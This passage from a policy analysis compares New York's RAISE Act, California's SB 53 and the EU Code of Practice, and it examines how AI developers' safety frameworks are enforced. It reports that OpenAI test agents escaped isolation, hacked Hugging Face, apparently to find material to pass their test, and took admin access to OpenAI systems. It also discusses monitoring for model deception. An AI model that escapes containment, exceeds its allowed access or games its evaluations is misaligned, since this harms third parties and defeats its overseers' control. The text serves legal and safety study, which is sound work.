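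Some lawyers treat the two duties as the same. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' required frameworks "identical", and the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that New York uses the same language. The topics are nearly identical, but the difference in the opening words could matter in court. A company could describe how it approaches outside testing by stating a general principle. To describe in detail how it handles outside testing, as New York requires, it would more naturally have to explain who tests which models, and when. New York's attorney general could use that wording against a framework that covers every topic in a sentence or two. However, the wording does not require better protections, so a detailed account of a weak practice would still comply.

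New York also gives the state more say over the schedule for internal-use summaries. A developer that wants a schedule other than every three months must request it, and the regulator must agree. In California the developer sets the alternative schedule itself, although Cooley describes the two states' duties as matching.

New York's office can pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the act. California has a similar clause, but it covers incident reports and reports from employees and does not mention the summaries. If a summary revealed that a developer had skipped a step in its framework, New York's attorney general would have a clearer way to find out.

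The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This limit excludes few commercial models, since a chatbot that New Yorkers can use would normally qualify. California's law has no express territorial limit, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that New York's is therefore more likely to survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that restricts state interference with interstate trade.

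New York, unlike California, exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The RAISE Act lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections, so an engineer in New York who reports that her employer has ignored its framework would have to rely on other laws for protection.

### New York's regulator, registration and fees

California's incident-reporting provisions let the Office of Emergency Services make rules only to designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's. In New York, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) implements the RAISE Act. DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and already collects reports of cyberattacks from companies it oversees.

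New York's AI oversight office still had a small staff in the autumn of 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a report by the local radio station WRFA, identifies him as Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act. It adds that existing department staff with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law. More full-time staff were due to follow.

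DIGIT opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A large frontier developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January 2027.

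Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement must give the developer's business names, its addresses and three points of contact. A privately held developer must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50% or more, so one with widely spread shareholders may have no owners to list. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of developers that have filed.

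Large developers pay the whole cost of administering the act, split into "pro rata" shares. The act does not specify whether these shares are equal or depend on a company's size. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, separate from the larger penalties for breaking a framework.

DIGIT will also have help reviewing company frameworks from a research centre at Binghamton University. Hochul opened the centre in November, with $55 million in donations and capital, to work with the office on these reviews and to evaluate advanced AI systems independently. It could supply some of the expertise that American meat inspectors lacked when they had to judge safety plans. But the centre's review is not an approval, and a developer can operate under a framework that the reviewers consider poor.

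### Rules the regulator could add

DIGIT can adopt regulations to implement the act. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended law, also lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The bill's examples are information about what happened after a critical safety incident, plans for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office. Developers currently only have to publish their frameworks, so the office could use this power to require them to send it a copy.

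The power is broad, but it seems to have limits, since the examples all concern information. A regulation that fixed a capability threshold or required particular protections would be hard to describe as a reporting requirement, and a developer could argue that the legislature had not authorised it.

DIGIT does not appear to have proposed a formal regulation by early December 2026, but it had issued guidance, which National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* summarises. The guidance requires summaries of internal-use risk within 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so a summary for the quarter ending 31 March 2027 would be due by 30 April. The attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

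Larger changes would have to come from the legislature. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill, RAISE Act 2.0, that would extend the law to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. The company with $480 million in revenue would then be covered if it had spent that much. The bill would also require annual outside safety audits, quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out, and a senior officer's certification of the company's filings. Hochul has separately suggested that the state could require a "kill switch" for AI systems. That would be a specific protection chosen by the state, unlike anything in the ten topics.

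## The duty to follow the published framework and its penalties

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large frontier developer to "implement" and "comply with" its own framework, so it may not write about the ten topics and then do something else. California's penalty provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), applies to any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

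A company implements a framework by assigning staff, writing procedures and paying for tests. It complies by acting as the text describes. A company that never appoints the release committee its framework provides for has failed to implement the framework, while one that appoints the committee but releases a model without waiting for its decision has failed to comply. The penalty provisions refer only to failure to comply, so an attorney general would have to present the missing committee as a departure from the text, which should be easy when the framework clearly provides for one.

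The legislatures asked developers to describe their practices, and many framework sentences are descriptions, such as "we test each new model for cyberattack skills". A developer could argue that it cannot violate a description. This argument looks weak because it would leave the duty to comply with little to apply to, but nobody can be sure how a court would treat it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and noted that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear".

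### What an attorney general would have to prove

Framework cases are civil, so the attorney general has to show that the company more likely than not broke its framework. The penalty provisions do not mention intent or harm, so a company can be liable for an accidental breach that injures no one. The severity of the violation does affect the size of the penalty.

Suppose a framework contains this sentence: "Before we release a model that reaches our biological threshold, an outside laboratory will test its safeguards." The attorney general must prove that the sentence was in force on the release date, that the model had reached the threshold, and that no outside laboratory had tested the safeguards. Contracts and the system card would settle most of this. Proving that the model had reached the threshold is harder, because the developer runs the evaluation. If the developer placed the model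 below the threshold, the state would have to show that the developer had misapplied its own method. A careful company lawyer would change the sentence to "a model that we determine has reached our threshold", and the case would then depend on what the company concluded, regardless of what the model could do.

If the framework instead says "We will arrange outside testing of safeguards as appropriate," a missing test does not by itself prove a breach. The attorney general must also show that testing was appropriate for this model, and neither statute sets a standard for that. The best evidence would be internal, such as an email in which safety staff asked for a test and a manager refused because of the launch date. A record showing that nobody had considered the question would also help. The case would be hard to win if the company had written a one-page memo explaining why it saw no need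 for a test. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks they assessed used such wording for important steps, including pausing development.

A third company might write, "We aim to lead the industry in independent testing." Releasing one model without independent testing is compatible with that aim, so the state would have to prove that the company never had the aim or did nothing towards it. The attorney general would do better to challenge the framework itself, because both states penalise a developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and a stated ambition does not describe how a company approaches outside testing. This argument is stronger in New York, where the description must be "in detail".

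Small changes in wording can determine whether a company has violated its framework. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain situations, but the August 2025 version said only that "we may notify" them. SB 53 did not yet apply to either version. If it had, failing to notify law enforcement in those situations could have violated the February version but not the August one.

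### False statements and the good-faith exception

Both states also prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. It applies to more than the documents the laws require, so a blog post or testimony to a legislative committee could violate it.

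A smaller developer can break the ban without facing its penalty, because the penalty provisions in both states cover only large frontier developers. A company with $480 million in revenue would violate SB 53 if it lied about its models' dangers or failed to report an incident, but it would owe nothing under that law. The attorney general would have to sue it under some other law.

The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a system card states that an outside laboratory tested a model's safeguards, as the framework requires, but the laboratory had tested an older version. If the laboratory mislabelled its report and the developer's staff had read it carefully, the exception probably protects the statement. If an executive sincerely believed that the test had taken place but never asked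 to see the report, a court could find the statement unreasonable. If she knew that the laboratory had tested the older version, the exception does not protect her company.

In each of these cases, the developer released a model without the test it had promised. The developer has still broken its framework, because the good-faith exception covers only the ban on false statements. Its honesty might reduce the penalty.

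The ban on false statements is most useful to the state when a framework is vague. A company whose framework promises outside testing "as appropriate" may tell customers that it sends every high-risk model to outside testers. The attorney general can check that claim against the facts, and a false claim could bring a penalty even if the company followed its framework.

### Changing the framework instead of breaking it

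A developer that no longer wants to keep a promise can lawfully remove it by amending its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

Companies have differed in how they explain such changes. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI and Google DeepMind loosened some of their commitments in 2025 without clear justification. Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally when it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, and explained its reasons at length.

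Critics can fairly call a rule weak if the company bound by it can rewrite it at any time. The ban on misleading statements should partly address this, because a company's justification for a change is a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company attributed a change to new research, but its minutes showed that it wanted to match a rival's launch date, it could face a penalty for the false explanation, even though it could lawfully have made the change and given the commercial reason.

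An amendment probably cannot excuse what a company has already done. Suppose a framework promises outside testing, but the developer releases a model without it on 10 March, then deletes the promise on 20 March after a journalist notices. The developer still failed to comply on 10 March. Neither statute makes amendments retroactive or cancels the penalty when a developer later corrects a breach. If amendments were retroactive, any company could escape the duty by rewriting its framework after an accusation.

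The case is harder to decide if the developer drops the testing promise before the release. Suppose it does so on 5 March, releases the model on 10 March and publishes the new framework on 4 April. The attorney general could argue that the developer must follow the text on its website, since the law requires it to publish the framework it complies with. The developer could reply that the law gives it 30 days to publish a modification it has already made, so the modification must take effect before publication.

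The developer's reading fits the wording better, but the developer would need dated evidence, such as a signed board decision, that the change came first. It also could not tell anyone in the meantime that it still followed the old promise. A cautious company would publish the new text before the release.

### Who can sue, and for how much

In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. New York's attorney general also enforces that state's act, and the text published by the New York State Senate rules out any private right of action under it. A rival company or a person harmed by a model therefore cannot enforce a framework in either state. But both laws preserve existing legal rights, so an injured person could still sue for negligence and try to use the developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence of carelessness. New York's act also preserves the developer's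 right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

New York originally set its maximum penalty at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster. The 2026 amendments cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million, closer to California's $1 million per violation.

The penalty provisions provide only for monetary penalties. They do not authorise a court to order a developer to withdraw a model or run a missing test, so an attorney general who wants such an order must rely on another law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did this in November 2026, suing OpenAI as a public nuisance and asking for changes to its practices and the surrender of profits.

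Neither legislature defined what counts as a single violation. Suppose a developer skips a promised test for three models and states in each model's system card that it followed its framework. The attorney general could count three missed tests and three false statements, for a maximum penalty of $6 million in California. The developer could reply that it made one decision to stop testing, so the missed tests are one violation.

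In New York, six violations could cost up to $16 million if every one after the first counts as a later violation, or up to $6 million if the higher limit applies only after a court has penalised the first. An attorney general might also try to count each day that an untested model stays on sale as a separate violation. But the legislature set a daily penalty for failing to register and not for breaking a framework, which suggests that it did not intend one here.

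Even the larger totals are small for a leading developer. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue and $16 million is 0.08%. Suppose a promised test would delay a release by a month and cost the company $50 million in lost sales. If the company cared only about money, it would skip the test and pay a $1 million penalty, even if it were certain the state would find out.

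Supporters of the laws can reply that developers risk more than the fine. The law firm Steptoe warns developers that enforcement could also damage their public goodwill. A lawsuit could also force a company to disclose embarrassing internal documents. These harms are real but hard to predict, and a company with few competitors may lose little business. Raising the fine would have a drawback too, because it would most affect the developers that make the most specific promises.

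### How a breach would come to light

Since neither state routinely inspects developers, officials depend on published documents, incident reports and people inside the companies. Outsiders can compare a framework with the transparency report for each new model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had made this comparison and alleged at least three breaches. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. Outsiders can check only promises that leave public evidence, so they cannot see how well a company guards its model weights or whether a committee met before a release.

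A safety incident may reveal that a developer has not followed its published framework. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires a report within 72 hours of the developer determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. New York's regulator may pass these reports to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. An attorney general can also demand information directly. In September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI and invited the public to send tips (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

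Breaches that are not publicly visible will probably come to light only if an employee reports them. California prohibits frontier developers from punishing covered employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. Employees need reasonable cause to believe that the violation occurred, but they do not have to show that it endangered anyone. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

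If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same step anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can issue an order protecting her while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), these provisions limit relief to such orders and legal fees. She would have to seek lost wages under another law, which SB 53 allows.

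The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as a sales engineer who learns that the company skipped a test, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The provisions also do not protect an employee who reports to a newspaper or a watchdog group. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary, without names, of the employee reports that the office has reviewed.

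Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the statute against ten principles for governing AI and concludes that it provides only "disclosure of intentions", without verified compliance. This understates the duty to comply, because the state can penalise a company for departing from its stated intentions. The criticism about verification is harder to answer, because no independent body has to check what a developer does. A New York bill whose sponsors include State Senator Andrew Gounardes would add outside verification that a developer follows its own framework. The verifier could not be an affiliate of the developer, but the developer would hire it, so it might be lenient to keep its client.

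## The first disputes over whether a developer followed its framework

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that OpenAI had skipped protections its own safety framework required. This was the first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53. In July, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Critics then raised the more serious question of whether the framework obliged OpenAI to stop developing the models involved. California sued OpenAI in November, but under laws much older than SB 53.

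### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why OpenAI rated this model High for cybersecurity, the first time it had done so at a launch. A model with this rating removes the obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the company's threshold on all three of its tests, which cover hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one.

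OpenAI did not regard this as proof that the model had reached the threshold, partly because the simulated network had no defenders who might notice an attack. But it could not rule out that possibility, so it applied the rating as a precaution, "activating the associated safeguards".

The dispute was about which safeguards a High rating requires. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, OpenAI must tighten its security, guard against misuse by the public, help others defend themselves, and have misalignment safeguards when it uses the model heavily in its internal work. Misalignment safeguards protect against the model itself, for example through monitoring that would catch it deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities.

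The Midas Project argued that the High rating alone required misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place before the release. The system card gives this some support. It describes OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards as layers designed to "impede and disrupt threat actors", meaning people who misuse the model. It also describes an isolated workspace that keeps the model off the internet by default, but presents this isolation as a product feature that users can loosen.

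OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intention in the system card. By its reading, a High rating required misalignment safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, which OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

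OpenAI's reading makes practical sense, because a model that cannot work for long without human help has less opportunity to sabotage its developer, however well it can hack. But OpenAI had to explain the condition in a separate document, published on the day of the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he had read the relevant documents and found no ambiguity. In his view, OpenAI was blaming the wording because it had neither followed its plan nor updated it. The watchdog's reading seems to fit the text better, since OpenAI itself treats the High rating as the trigger for the safeguards.

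OpenAI could have avoided the argument by amending its framework before the release. It had until about 7 March to publish the autonomy condition if that was a new and material change, but had nothing to publish if the condition had always been part of the rule. Calling the old wording ambiguous allowed the company to defend the release without admitting that it had relaxed a safety rule.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI relied on indirect tests of long-range autonomy and on the judgement of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI assumed the model might have dangerous hacking abilities because it could not rule them out, but assumed it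 lacked long-range autonomy because tests had not shown any. A developer can choose a different standard of proof for each ability, but readers can check its decisions only if it says which standard applies to each.

The choice of reading would change what the Attorney General had to prove in court. On the watchdog's reading, he would have to prove that OpenAI used a High-rated model heavily inside the company without the safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, he would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, relying mostly on tests that the company designed and ran. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the state could ask a court to treat an unclear framework the same way. But SB 53 contains no such rule, and a judge might hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a sentence with two reasonable meanings.

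Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of developers. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have brought a case over the release as of early December 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the promise to halt development

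In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents running on its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and on a more capable unreleased model. It ran the test without the filters that restrict its public products. The agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. They were active in its systems for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July.

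The break-in raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had reached Critical, the framework's highest rating. A model qualifies if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI promises in the framework to "halt further development" until it has "specified" protections and security standards that are strong enough for a Critical model.

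Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the definition. Johnston agreed that a plain reading suggested it did, because the agents had worked all weekend without direction and had combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI owed the public a much fuller explanation of its threshold.

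Johnston also identified the best argument on the other side. To qualify by finding unknown flaws, a model must be able to find them at "all severity levels", and the flaws used in July may not have included the most severe kind, which gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. This argument does not affect the other way of qualifying, which concerns strategy. On that test, OpenAI could argue that the agents' strategy was not new or that Hugging Face was not well defended. It would be harder to argue that the agents had human guidance, since nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening.

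OpenAI made none of these arguments at the time. When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, a spokesperson said the incident was unprecedented and the company was reviewing it with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Until July OpenAI had treated GPT-5.6 as High. In February it had reasoned that a model gets a rating when the company cannot rule out that the model belongs there. Under the same approach, it would have had a strong reason to apply the Critical rating at once. The framework may not have required that approach, though, and the critics' case would be weaker if a Critical rating required proof.

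The promise to halt is also narrower than it first appears. Read literally, it lets OpenAI resume development once it has "specified" adequate standards, which could mean writing them down before putting them into practice. Calvin asked the company a stricter question, whether it would actually have the safeguards before proceeding. A court would probably have to look at the rest of the framework to decide which meaning applies.

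Nolan's July article describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, while her February article describes the company's safety commitments as legally binding under SB 53. The February description fits the statute better if the Preparedness Framework is, or is part of, the document that OpenAI published to comply with SB 53. In that case, continuing to develop a Critical model without the promised halt would be a breach.

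The incident also revived the February dispute. The agents had operated independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer easily claim that its most advanced models lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. That admission is probably the most useful fact for anyone alleging a breach. OpenAI could still reply that a test is not heavy internal use, and that it did not know how autonomous the models were until the test went wrong. The July events involved newer models, so they do not show that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex.

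It is less clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in to the state as a critical safety incident. The break-in is not known to have hurt anyone or caused catastrophic damage, so it could qualify only if the model deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. That category excludes tests designed to provoke deception. The exclusion might not apply to the July test, which was designed to measure hacking, but the state would still have to prove both the deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

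### From a preservation letter to a subpoena

The first joint demand from state officials came from outside California. In a letter dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve records in 11 categories. These included the company's safety procedures for evaluations and any employee's recommendation for stronger safeguards. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers and suggested that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They did not mention SB 53, which only California's Attorney General can enforce. OpenAI said it took their questions seriously, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

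The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop all evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. This request partly conflicts with the purpose of a safety framework, which depends on such evaluations. If OpenAI stopped testing but kept developing its models, it would be less likely to notice that a model had become Critical. But running the tests in a poorly contained environment would be dangerous.

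In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident. His office said it was also monitoring whether the AI industry complied with California law, which would include SB 53. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September.

Bonta alleges in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI then supplied little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation and says it briefed Bonta's office several times.

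According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, and adds that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The gap does not by itself prove a breach of SB 53, because the statute does not require a developer to publish every loss of control, and most of these events may have fallen outside its definition of a critical safety incident. But it shows how much of a developer's safety record can stay out of public view under a disclosure law.

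### What California pleaded in November

Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He alleges that the company knew its experimental models behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards for testing, and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges other intrusions, including one into Australian government websites in June, and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

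Some of the alleged failures came after OpenAI had tightened its security. On 20 September an agent in a training run escaped its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stopped it.

The complaint's title page cites two legal grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes only those two claims. California therefore does not appear to have asked for the penalty that SB 53 sets for breaking a framework.

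| Law | What the state must show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | For example, a breach of the developer's own framework or a materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Court orders to change conduct, return of money or property, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant |
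| Public nuisance | Conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people | A court order to end the nuisance |

The older laws carry smaller penalties than SB 53 but allow stronger court orders, such as one requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law would equal a single maximum penalty under SB 53 only if a judge found 200 violations by each of the two named defendants. Under the older laws, the state also would not have to prove that a model had reached the Critical threshold, whose wording even OpenAI's critics find uncertain. It could prove deception by comparing what OpenAI told the public about its controls with what happened in the tests.

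SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law treats a practice as unlawful if it breaks another law, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 to prove unfair competition. Bonta alleges in the opening paragraphs that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", a phrase close to SB 53's ban on failing to comply with a published framework. But he uses it to argue that the company's public assurances were misleading, and he names neither SB 53 nor the Preparedness Framework in that passage.

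If the state relies on SB 53 in this way, the court will have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework is the document the statute covers and what its clauses on High and Critical models mean. It would be the first court to interpret a safety framework. If the state won, a breach could also lead to a court order, which SB 53's penalty provision does not authorise. District attorneys and private parties who had lost money might then try the same argument, since they can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI could respond that the legislature allowed only the Attorney General to enforce frameworks.

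If the state does not rely on SB 53, the court can decide the whole case without interpreting OpenAI's framework or ruling on whether the company followed it. The duty to comply would then remain untested almost a year after it took effect, and other developers would learn little about how closely they must follow their own frameworks.

The lawsuit could still produce the evidence a later framework case would need. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge might order better monitoring, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could reveal more about what happened. Emails about whether the unreleased model was Critical, or about who decided to run the test without stronger monitoring, would be hard to get any other way. But they may never become public if the parties settle first.

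### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's main public defence is that California has singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. The complaint has some force, since Anthropic and Meta have said that their own systems broke into places they should not have, and Bonta has sued only OpenAI. But the argument could hurt OpenAI in court, because a problem known across the industry is easier to foresee, and Bonta argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable.

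Spokesperson Drew Pusateri also told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions or goals. In its account of the incident, published on 26 August, OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and more monitoring. It had also called that month for a stronger SB 53. These steps could persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary, but they do not show whether OpenAI followed its framework in July.

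Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations by early December, and OpenAI does not appear to have filed an answer to the complaint.

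## The safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice

California's lawsuit may end without a ruling on whether OpenAI followed its own framework. The European Commission can rely on a wider duty, because the EU AI Act requires the largest developers to control the dangers of their models regardless of what they have promised. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice describes one accepted way to do this. Its ten commitments fill about 20 pages before the appendices and are far more detailed than the ten topics in SB 53.

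### From the AI Act to the Code

The AI Act applies to providers, meaning companies that develop a general-purpose model and put it on the EU market. All providers must document their models and have a copyright policy. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attackers. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Californian and New York laws.

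The experts who drafted the Code turned these short duties into instructions. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. A signatory can therefore point to it when the AI Office asks how it meets Article 55. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

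A provider that does not sign the Code must show by other means that it meets the four duties, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. It could write its own framework and use its own tests, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that they were adequate. It could also copy parts of the Code.

Unlike in California, breaking a framework is not in itself an offence in the EU. To fine a company that had broken its Framework, the Commission would have to argue that breaking it left a systemic risk unassessed or uncontrolled, or breached another duty in the Act.

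### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the drafters of "overreach" in the rest, according to TechInformed. It must therefore show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

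Meta refused to sign any part of the Code in July 2025, arguing that it restricts innovation, and was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. TechInformed noted that no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Zhipu, which had signed the Seoul commitments, was also missing from the September 2026 list, as were DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Euronews (2025) reported about 26 first signatories, so at least four companies had dropped off the list by September 2026. The Commission warns that new signatures can take time to appear, but that delay would not explain why existing names have disappeared.

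The chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, so many signatories probably never have to write a Safety and Security Framework. Other companies can choose to sign the chapter.

### Writing and keeping a Framework

The first commitment requires each signatory to write a Framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date. The Framework must be "state-of-the-art", defined as going beyond the best practice providers already accept. It must also describe how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks, who inside the company is responsible, and whether governments or other outsiders have any say in the decision to proceed with a model.

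The Framework must also set systemic risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds, and describe the mitigations that each tier requires. For each risk with tiers, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. For example, a company whose best model is at the second tier for cyberattacks might write that it expects to reach the third between March and September of the next year. Such a forecast would give officials some warning of dangerous abilities before they appear, but SB 53 does not require one.

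A Framework counts as confirmed once it has the approvals the company's own procedures require. The company then runs light evaluations at trigger points it has chosen, such as a given amount of training computation or growth in the number of users. It must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market.

The company reviews its Framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it. In the review, it must record every failure to follow the Framework, explain why it happened, and plan a remedy if it could recur. Each new version needs a log of what changed and why.

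California does not require developers to write down their own breaches in this way. But signatories don't have to send the review to the AI Office, so the office would have to ask for it. Companies also have a reason to keep the list of failures short if they know it could become evidence against them.

### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Signatories must assess four risks for every model with systemic risk, although they can rely on earlier work where it still applies:

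- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
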